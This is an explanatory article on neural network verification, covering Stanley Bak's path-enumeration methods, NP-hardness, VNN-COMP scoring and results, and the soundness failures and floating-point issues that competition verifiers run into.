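# Stanley Bak on what neural network verification can guarantee and how far it scales

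## What a neural network verifier proves, and why the worst case is exponential

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. Testing runs the network on one input at a time, and even a very large test leaves gaps because the inputs are usually real numbers, so there are infinitely many. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole set at once. It tries either to prove that a stated condition holds throughout the set or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition. The field grew out of the formal verification of circuits and software. Much of its work concerns networks whose only nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

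Stanley Bak, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, writes such verifiers and helps run VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which compares them. He received his doctorate from the University of Illinois in 2013 and then joined the US Air Force Research Laboratory, where he worked in the Aerospace Systems Directorate's verification and validation group, according to his current Stony Brook profile. He left the Air Force in 2018 and joined Stony Brook in autumn 2020, according to the university's page *Stanley Bak*. He wrote the verifier nnenum, and VNN-COMP lists him and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University as general chairs for 2026. The slides for his November 2021 seminar talk, Stony Brook University's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021), divide the title question into "Theoretically?" and "Practically?", which have very different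 answers.

### The form of a query

A verification query consists of a set of allowed inputs, a network, and a set of forbidden outputs. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) say the property holds exactly when the set of outputs the network can produce from the allowed inputs shares no point with the forbidden set. They describe the allowed and forbidden sets by linear inequalities, which limits what a user can ask. A user can specify that each of five input numbers lies in a given interval, but not that a picture shows a pedestrian. In the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), each query also has a time limit, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing on that query.

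Bak's talks return to two standard examples. One comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is awkward for certified avionics hardware, so researchers compressed the table into 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested their verifier on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), and the field has used them ever since. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest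 score.

Property 3 of this benchmark concerns an intruder dead ahead and closing. The input set contains every situation in which

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
- its bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so that the two fly almost directly at each other,
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

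The forbidden set contains every output in which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. A proof therefore means that the network will command some turn, but not necessarily a sensible one, since a network that always advised a strong left would pass.

Counterexamples also need careful reading. Katz and colleagues left three of the 45 networks out of property 3. When Bak and colleagues tested the property on all 45, it failed on exactly those three. These networks cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last another 60 seconds or more, so "clear of conflict" is arguably the right answer. Bak and colleagues also found property 1 strange because it caps the absolute score for "clear of conflict" at 1,500, although only the relative scores decide the advisory. On one network, that score never reaches 1.

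Bak's other example is the absence of adversarial examples, small deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier change its answer. The query takes one image x, lets every pixel vary by at most δ, and checks that no other class overtakes the original one. A network that passes is locally robust at that image, which Katz and colleagues define formally as assigning the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. This does not establish that the original label was correct, and the guarantee does not carry over to other images. Katz and colleagues also tried a global version, which compares two copies of a network on any pair of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

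A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns "proved" or "violated". SuperSimple, an entrant that Ladner and colleagues describe, is sound but incomplete. It searches briefly for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network, optimises from the most promising samples, and reports "proved" if all the outputs it has computed lie outside the forbidden set. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

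Property 3 and local robustness are both open-loop properties, which are conditions on the inputs and outputs of a single run of the network. A closed-loop property concerns how the network and the physical system it controls behave together over time, such as whether a car that the network steers keeps a safe distance, or whether two aircraft miss each other after the turn.

### How a set passes through a ReLU layer

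Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, which together make an affine map, and then applies ReLU to every coordinate. A verifier of the kind Bak builds performs the same operations on a set of points instead of a single input. The affine map is easy to apply because it only rotates, stretches and shifts the set, but ReLU is harder. For each neuron, the verifier looks for the lowest value l and the highest value u that the neuron's input can take anywhere in the set. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In both cases it acts as a linear function over the whole set. If l is negative and u is positive, it does not, and the verifier has to choose how to handle it.

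It can split the set along the line where the neuron's input equals zero. The neuron is then linear on each part, and the analysis stays exact, but there are now two sets to carry through the rest of the network. Alternatively it can overapproximate: it replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a simpler region that contains it. The tightest convex region for one neuron is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), or in inequalities

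y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This keeps a single set, which now includes some outputs that the network cannot produce. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. If it contains any, the verifier has not yet established whether the network can produce them.

Bak's tools represent the moving set as a star set, an affine image of a polytope. It consists of all points c + Vα for which α satisfies the inequalities Cα ≤ d. An affine map changes only c and V, and a split adds one inequality, rewritten in terms of α, so the verifier can process a whole ReLU network without approximation. But finding the bounds l and u on a neuron's input requires solving a linear program for each bound. A zonotope, the special case in which α ranges over a box, needs only a simple loop to compute its bounds but cannot represent a split exactly. Bak and colleagues therefore use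 both. The zonotope rules out most of the impossible splits, and the verifier solves a linear program only where the zonotope's bounds do not determine the sign of a neuron's input.

A network with one input illustrates the tradeoff between splitting and overapproximation. The input x ranges over [−1, 1], two separate neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output is their difference, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Suppose the verifier must prove that y ≤ 0.25.

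Interval arithmetic, the crudest overapproximation, uses only the fact that each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], which gives y ≤ 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle bounds the first neuron's output above by (x + 1)/2 and the second's below by max(x, 0), so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(x, 0). This bound peaks at 0.5 when x = 0, because the relaxation allows the first neuron to output 0.5 there while the second outputs 0. That is still too loose to prove the property. Of the three methods, only splitting proves it. When x ≥ 0 both neurons output x, and when x ≤ 0 both output 0, so y = 0 in each case. Bak makes the general point in the Stony Brook University slides that the triangle is tight for a single neuron but can be conservative for several together.

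Two neurons can have up to four on/off patterns. Only two occur here, both on or both off, because the neurons take the same input x. A mixed pattern would require both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which holds only at the boundary point x = 0. When a verifier splits on the first neuron, the second is already fixed in each half, so the verifier ends with two sets.

Most practical verifiers combine case splitting and overapproximation in a scheme called branch and bound. They split the query into cases, bound the output in each, and split again where the bounds fail. The order of the two steps is an engineering choice. A common approach overapproximates everywhere at first and refines after a failure. Bak objects that these early overapproximations often fail and can take a long time to do so. His alternative, execution-guided overapproximation, keeps splitting until it has verified one branch of the search,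 then tries overapproximation from the tips of the search tree.

### NP-completeness

If every neuron straddles zero and the verifier splits each time, n neurons produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. This is a reason to think that no cleverer method avoids this kind of growth in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for one would yield a polynomial-time method for all. Nobody has found such a method, and every known complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case. For a verifier, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. A proposed counterexample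 is easy to check by running the network, but in general there is no similarly short certificate that none exists.

The hardness argument encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s).

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It negates a variable x by computing 1 − x. For each clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all are 0. Without the ReLU, a clause with two or three true entries would count for more than 1. A final node adds up the clause values. With three clauses, the output equals 3 exactly when the whole formula is true, so a verifier that decides whether the output can equal 3 also solves the puzzle. A verifier that was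 fast on every ReLU network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Real-valued inputs complicate this, because a variable could still take a value such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added a gadget that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε, which they believed forced x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that it doesn't, because both terms are zero at x = 2ε and the gadget accepts that value. They replaced the gadget with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

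Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the theorem, membership in NP. The original argument was to guess an input and run the network on it, but it didn't show that a suitable input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which side of zero each neuron falls on. That leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time and which provides the missing limit on digits. They never doubted the theorem itself, and Katz's group had already fixed the gadget differently in a later paper.

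In the repaired proofs, Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. For any fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the running time still grows exponentially with the limit. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the encoding to build a competition benchmark from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Because he knows whether each formula is satisfiable, he knows the right verdict for each network.

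### From 2³⁰⁰ to the cases that occur

Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrated the result for an audience with a network the size of those in ACAS Xu. Each ReLU neuron can in theory double the number of sets, so 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ sets, a 91-digit number. He then asked whether this happens in practice, and said that one would first need to define "in practice".

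That caution is warranted because NP-completeness describes all networks and properties together, as they grow without limit. It implies that some queries are hard, but not that any particular one is. Elementary geometry shows that an ACAS Xu network can't produce all 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns of its neurons. The network has only five inputs, and in five dimensions the 50 neurons of a layer can cut a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, far fewer than the layer's 2⁵⁰ on/off patterns. Six such layers give at most about 10³⁸ pieces, whatever the weights. That is still far too many to enumerate, but the bound doesn't account for how many cuts actually pass through the input set in question.

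Measured counts are far smaller still. Bak and colleagues enumerated every path, meaning every on/off pattern that inputs in the set actually produce. They counted 338,600 paths for property 9 on its one network, and 484,555 for property 2 on a network that no tool had solved in an earlier evaluation. The second count took about 11 minutes on a single laptop thread. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect with a different algorithm. Across the 42 networks on which they proved property 3, their program made 52,080 splits in total, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22 out of a possible 300. After the program had split on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

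The size of the input set matters as much as the network. At one test point on an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. A wider set takes longer because it crosses more of the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. Property 7 covers its network's entire input space. Katz and colleagues' attempt to verify it timed out, and Bak and colleagues later went through hundreds of millions of paths before they found a violation.

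Networks that process images don't have the advantage of few inputs. Bak and colleagues could run their method on perception networks with thousands of neurons when the perturbation was small enough. But they judged path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large, and they expected overapproximation with refinement to work better. They reasoned that since no exact method can work well on every instance, researchers have to judge improvements on a chosen set of benchmarks.

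## Competition results: how far verification scales

In practice, Bak responds to the exponential worst case with performance engineering. He finds the step that takes the most time, then replaces it with a faster one that is still precise enough. In the Stony Brook University slides, he calls these steps "Measure Don't Guess" and "using the appropriate level of abstraction". In his path enumeration code, the bottleneck was linear programming, because each neuron needed two linear programs, one for each of the bounds l and u.

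### Fewer linear programs

The verifier usually only has to check whether zero lies between a neuron's lower and upper input bounds, l and u. Bak and colleagues therefore carry one concrete point of the set through the network along with the set. If a neuron's input is positive at that point, u must be positive too, so solving one linear program for l shows whether the neuron needs a split.

Each star set has an accompanying zonotope, and using it as a prefilter often makes even that one unnecessary. But a split adds an inequality only to the star set, so the zonotope becomes too large and rules out fewer splits as the search goes deeper.

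Domain contraction reduces this problem. The star set and its zonotope share the center c and matrix V, so the zonotope depends only on the box in which α ranges, and the verifier can shrink that box after each split. Suppose α₁ and α₂ both range over [−1, 1] and a split adds α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. Neither coordinate can now exceed 0, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. Bak and colleagues tried two versions. One solves linear programs to find the tightest box given all the constraints so far, and the other uses only the newest constraint and no linear programs. The second gives looser boxes but was faster overall on the ACAS Xu networks.

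They measured these changes on 180 ACAS Xu instances (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), on a laptop with a ten-minute limit per instance:

- Breadth-first search solved about 90.
- Depth-first search solved about 120, mainly because it reaches an output early and can stop at the first violation.
- Adding the concrete point and the zonotope prefilter raised the count to about 145.
- The full method, with domain contraction and 12 parallel threads, solved all 180.

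On property 9, the optimized program was about 150 times faster than NNV, an earlier star-set tool, although both explored the same paths. It also beat Neurify and ERAN, two tools that overapproximate and refine. NNV was slower than both of them, so a comparison that used only NNV to represent path enumeration would have wrongly favored overapproximation for this query. However, Neurify was faster than the optimized program on most of the instances that Neurify finished, especially on property 1. There, the possible outputs lie so far from the forbidden set that one coarse overapproximation is enough, while path enumeration still has to visit every path.

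### When to overapproximate

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared levels of abstraction on property 3, which holds on 42 of the 45 networks. Exact star sets decided all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds, compared with 28,454 for Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues. A single overapproximated star set took 52 seconds and proved the property on 29 of the 42 networks, while plain zonotopes took 3 seconds and proved it on two.

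Bak's tool nnenum, described in his paper *nnenum* (2021), combines splitting with overapproximation. It works in execution-guided order, from the leaves of the search tree towards the root. The usual scheme, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts at the root, where many neurons are still undecided and their errors accumulate. Few undecided neurons remain at the leaves, so overapproximating with a single set is more likely to succeed there. The drawback is some unnecessary splitting on queries such as property 1, which a coarse set could have settled at the root.

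### How VNN-COMP measures scale

Tool authors can choose benchmarks that suit their own methods, so VNN-COMP was set up to make comparisons fairer. All tools read networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNN-LIB format. The organizers run every tool on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. A team can pick 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or fewer processors with a card that has 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants choose their tools' settings before the organizers publish the final test sets.

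A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, so a proposer with 100 instances can give each 3.6 minutes, though two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded the total. Tools earn the same points for a correct proof as for a valid counterexample, lose points for wrong answers, and get nothing extra for finishing early. The organizers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for form the regular track, and the others with at least one vote form the extended track.

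In 2020, six tools submitted results on ACAS Xu. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, plus six extended benchmarks with 245 instances.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu offers the longest record of progress on a fixed task. The benchmark now has 186 instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Bak described the original 2017 running times as "seconds to days", with some instances unsolved. Three years later, the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 each took under ten minutes on his laptop. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN, the French tool PyRAT, and vibecheck, a new tool from Bak's group, each solved all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many of the α,β-CROWN runs took about two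 seconds.

Some of this gain comes from hardware, since the three tools ran on machines with graphics cards. Some may also come from familiarity with the test networks. Bak and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they might be overfitting their optimizations to these networks, though they thought the networks were similar in size and number of inputs to others used for control. Queries on networks with 300 neurons and five inputs went from difficult to routine, but these results don't establish how well the same methods work on larger networks.

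### Bound propagation with and without splitting

α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois. While nnenum follows a set through the network, α,β-CROWN draws one straight line above the ReLU graph and one below for each undecided neuron. It combines these lines layer by layer until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the input. This is mostly matrix arithmetic, which graphics cards do fast.

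The line above is the top edge of the triangle. The line below can be y = ax for any slope a between 0 and 1, and the "α" in the name refers to tuning such slopes by gradient ascent. The two-neuron network whose output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0 shows the effect. For x in [−1, 1], the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ax.

With a = 0 or a = 1, the worst case is 1. With a = ½, the bound is ½ everywhere, which matches the triangle's bound and is the best any slope can give. The verifier therefore can't prove y ≤ 0.25 until it splits at x = 0. The "β" refers to a way of including such splits in the bound propagation without a linear program. The tool adds cutting planes to tighten the bounds further, and it can call a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

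SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, shows how much the splitting contributes. It uses gradient-based attacks and the same kind of bounds with tuned slopes, but it never splits. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the two tools:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN proofs | α,β-CROWN counterexamples | SuperSimple proofs | SuperSimple counterexamples |
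|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,007 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 161 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 | 38 |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 150 | 121 | 29 | 120 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Challenging certified training (images) | 60 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

In total, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), while SuperSimple solved 1,551 (46%). The difference was mostly in proofs, as SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On MalBeWare, splitting added almost nothing, and one of Kaulen's stated aims for SuperSimple is to expose benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good verifiers.

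The small networks in safeNLP also raise both tools' totals. They have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and they account for nearly a third of all instances. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved 91% and SuperSimple 32%. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances, but 154 of those answers were counterexamples.

The 2026 ranking matches Bak and colleagues' 2020 expectation that path enumeration would not suit perception networks. The best tools combined bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound. Bak's older tool, nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors, came 11th of 13, although it solved every instance of two benchmarks with smaller networks. The newer vibecheck, with its own branch and bound solver for graphics cards, came second.

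### Image classifiers and vision transformers

On CIFAR-100, where the networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances (80%) at 100 seconds each. On the certified-training benchmark it solved 38 of 60 (63.3%), which is surprisingly low given that certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

Kaulen built this benchmark from a much larger experiment. He trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out. The rate varied widely. For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, 6.6% of queries timed out on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider version. The wider network was slightly more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN proved a smaller share of its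 answers robust (60.3% against 66.0%). Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since better networks have limited practical value if nobody can prove their guarantees in reasonable time.

Vision transformers are even harder to verify. To make them tractable, the α,β-CROWN team cut its two models down to two and three layers and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. The resulting models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 instances for changes of up to 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and received no penalty. But the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the lack of a penalty is little evidence that ACT's proofs are sound.

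No tool proved any instance for the binarized networks that recognize traffic signs, whose weights or activations are restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples.

### VGG-16 and the weakness of parameter counts

In the 2021 slides Bak used VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, to show how an exact set representation runs out of memory. Suppose every value in the input image may vary independently. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and each needs its own coordinate of α, called a generator. The first layer produces 224 × 224 × 64 values, about 3.2 million. The matrix V needs one entry for every pairing of a first-layer value with a generator, and at 4 bytes per entry the total is

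150,528 × 3,211,264 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.9 terabytes.

All this comes before the verifier has checked whether any neuron needs a split. The largest memory on the competition's machines is 256 gigabytes.

Bak also proposed the competition's VGGNet16 benchmark, which has 18 instances on one network with 138 million parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18, vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each, while nnenum proved none. Bound propagation can avoid the huge matrix by carrying the coefficients for one output condition backwards through the network. At the first layer these are 3.2 million numbers, or about 13 megabytes, though the verifier must also find bounds for the intermediate neurons. The instances also differ greatly in difficulty. Some let only one input value change, which needs only one generator, and others let all 150,528 change. The benchmark description doesn't give the size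 of the changes, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score doesn't establish how large a change the network can withstand.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The synthetic networks in TLLVerifyBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools solved all 32 instances. The shrunken vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they have 3,072 inputs and use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

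Difficulty also depends on the number of unstable neurons, those whose input can fall on either side of zero within the input set. A larger perturbation usually creates more of them, but how the network was trained can matter more. When Kaulen trained and tested his CIFAR-10 networks for changes of 8/255, four times as large, only 1.3% of queries timed out, probably because training for the larger radius more strongly favours networks with tight bounds. This training also lowered the networks' accuracy, to about 57%.

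ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function the network computes stays the same. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

### How benchmark selection shapes the rates

α,β-CROWN's 80% solving rate on CIFAR-100 excludes the easiest cases, because the proposers first removed every image that CROWN, a basic form of bound propagation, could already prove. This lowers the rate for every tool and helps explain why SuperSimple has no proofs there. The certified-training set is even more selective. For each network, Kaulen drew three of the ten instances from those on which α,β-CROWN had timed out at 1,000 seconds, so 18 of the 60 were known failures of the eventual winner. Its 63.3% on this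 set is close to what one would expect from that selection, and the 5% timeout rate on the full test sets better describes how often the tool fails on such networks.

Other choices raise the rates. Five tools solved at least 98 of the 100 instances of MetaRoom, which tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when its camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. For the object detection benchmark, the proposers replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a standard detector, with a much smaller network. Proposers also have an interest in the outcome. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, although other participants had to vote for them.

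The overall rates don't show a trend either, because the set of benchmarks changes from year to year. One of the ideas Ladner and colleagues suggest for future competitions is to include scored benchmarks designed to track progress between years.

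## Tests of the verifiers: wrong answers and floating-point arithmetic

The competition's solving rates include any "proved" answer that no other tool refutes. Such an answer can be false because the verifier has a bug, or because it treated the network's arithmetic as exact when the network in use rounds its intermediate results.

### Rounding

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, as a limited number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. A computer that adds from left to right in single precision gets 16,777,216 from the first two terms and 0 in total. If it adds the two large terms first, it gets 1. A verifier based on real-number arithmetic can correctly prove that the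 sum is at least 0.5, but a network that adds from left to right in single precision will still violate this property.

Rounding errors in trained networks are usually far smaller than this, so they matter mainly where two outputs are almost equal, but an attacker can look for such places. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed adversarial images that exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. They also showed that someone who can alter a network's weights or architecture can make the bound propagation method CROWN return wrong results.

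CROWN is vulnerable because verifiers also round their calculations. If a tool computes a lower bound of 0.0000001 for the winning margin, the true bound may be slightly below zero. A tool can guard against this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT is the only competition entrant whose developers advertise floating-point soundness. Their 2025 description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, made the claim without qualification, and PyRAT ran that year on a machine with no graphics card. The 2026 description limits the claim to ordinary processors (CPUs), but PyRAT ran that year on a machine with a graphics card, so the claim doesn't cover anything PyRAT computed on the card.

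*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues more broadly that existing sound verifiers have the wrong target, because they bound the output of the full-precision model while users run a rounded version of it. Verifying the program that implements the network, including its rounding, would close this gap in principle, but general-purpose software verifiers often fail at it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 such tasks. No tool correctly proved more than 76 properties in any configuration. In its basic configuration, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones, all of them false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. PeSCo reported proofs of ten false properties.

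### How VNN-COMP handles disagreement

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, a penalty the organizers raised after 2022. One error cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

That calculation assumes the organizers catch every error. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so any tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input themselves. If the input violates the property, every "proved" answer is wrong. If no tool supplies a working counterexample, the "proved" answers stand. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, criticize this arrangement because it assumes the verifiers are sound.

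SobolBox's developer says its "proved" answers are unsound, yet the 2026 competition credited it with 204 of them and recorded only two faults of any kind against it.

Counterexamples very close to the boundary of the constraints also cause trouble. To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being checked. For example, a network might return its input, y = x, with allowed inputs from 0 to 1 and forbidden outputs of 1.00005 or more. The property holds, because y never exceeds 1. But if the rules allow inputs to miss their limits by up to 0.0001, x = 1.00006 is an acceptable counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be correct under the rules. Troxell and colleagues write that the 2025 competition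 used majority voting when tools disagreed because of tolerances.

Since 2026, the rules have required the submitted input to satisfy the original input constraints exactly. The organizers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the output. If the output is exactly within the forbidden set, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that answered "proved". If the output misses the set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample avoids the penalty, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools. In the example, the organizers would now reject x = 1.00006 but tolerate x = 1, whose output is within 0.00005 of the forbidden set.

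Ladner and colleagues write that these tolerated answers received full points, but they also write that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score. If the first statement is correct, two contradictory answers can still both earn points, but a tolerated answer can no longer cause a correct proof to be marked wrong.

The organizers call the new rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact value that most verifiers analyze. An input very close to the boundary may be a counterexample in one implementation and not in another. In principle, a tool could give the correct answer for the real-number network and still lose 150 points because of a violation caused only by ONNX Runtime's rounding. Using a fixed software version makes the competition's decision repeatable, but it doesn't define "violated" for every implementation.

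### The errors recorded in 2026

For the regular track, Ladner and colleagues publish a single count per tool of incorrect results and missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools, including PyRAT and vibecheck, have no recorded faults.

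These counts mix two faults of very different seriousness. A false proof means that the verifier is unsound, while a missing or unusable counterexample may only mean that the tool reached the right answer and then wrote a bad file. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug of the second kind for part of its poor result. The published total doesn't show how many of nnenum's 58 faults were false proofs, so it doesn't establish that nnenum is unsound. If each fault drew the full penalty, though, together they would cancel 870 correct answers, and nnenum solved only 1,378 instances.

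### Networks with known answers

A more direct test gives verifiers queries whose answers are already known. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples in small networks. For each of ten random inputs per network, they picked a point near the edge of the allowed box and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to classify correctly any other inputs an attack could find. They then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and dropped the instances on which an attack succeeded. This left 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks. Each network also has ten ordinary inputs, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

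The counterexamples must be hard to find because most verifiers begin with a quick attack and skip the proof if it succeeds. An easy counterexample therefore doesn't test the part of the program that produces proofs.

Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested gave false proofs. When they split on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools computed their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds without warning when a window did not start where the last one ended. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The bug also weakens the case for settling disputes by vote, since two tools that share a library can make the same mistake.

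The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how it interacts with the commercial solver Gurobi, but they haven't found the cause. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou had reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, which later turned out to be unsound. No competitor could refute them at the time, because none had found a counterexample to any instance. ACT's 200 unpenalized proofs in 2026 came from the same benchmark.

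The competition now includes its own version of SoundnessBench, with 60 instances on two networks. It also includes SAT ReLU, Manino's benchmark of encoded 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, which can expose tools that wrongly answer "proved" for a puzzle with a solution or "violated" for one without. Under the ordinary rule, a false proof earns 10 points if no tool finds the planted counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers, like those in these benchmarks, as the ground truth.

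Troxell and colleagues tested for false alarms instead, with 225 instances on which the property should hold. One of their constructions starts with the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t whenever x lies between a and b. If the allowed inputs all lie in that range, the rest of the network always receives the same value and can't change its answer, however deep it is. For another group of instances, they used an optimization solver to compute the distance to the nearest counterexample, then set the allowed perturbation just below it, for example at 99.9% of that distance.

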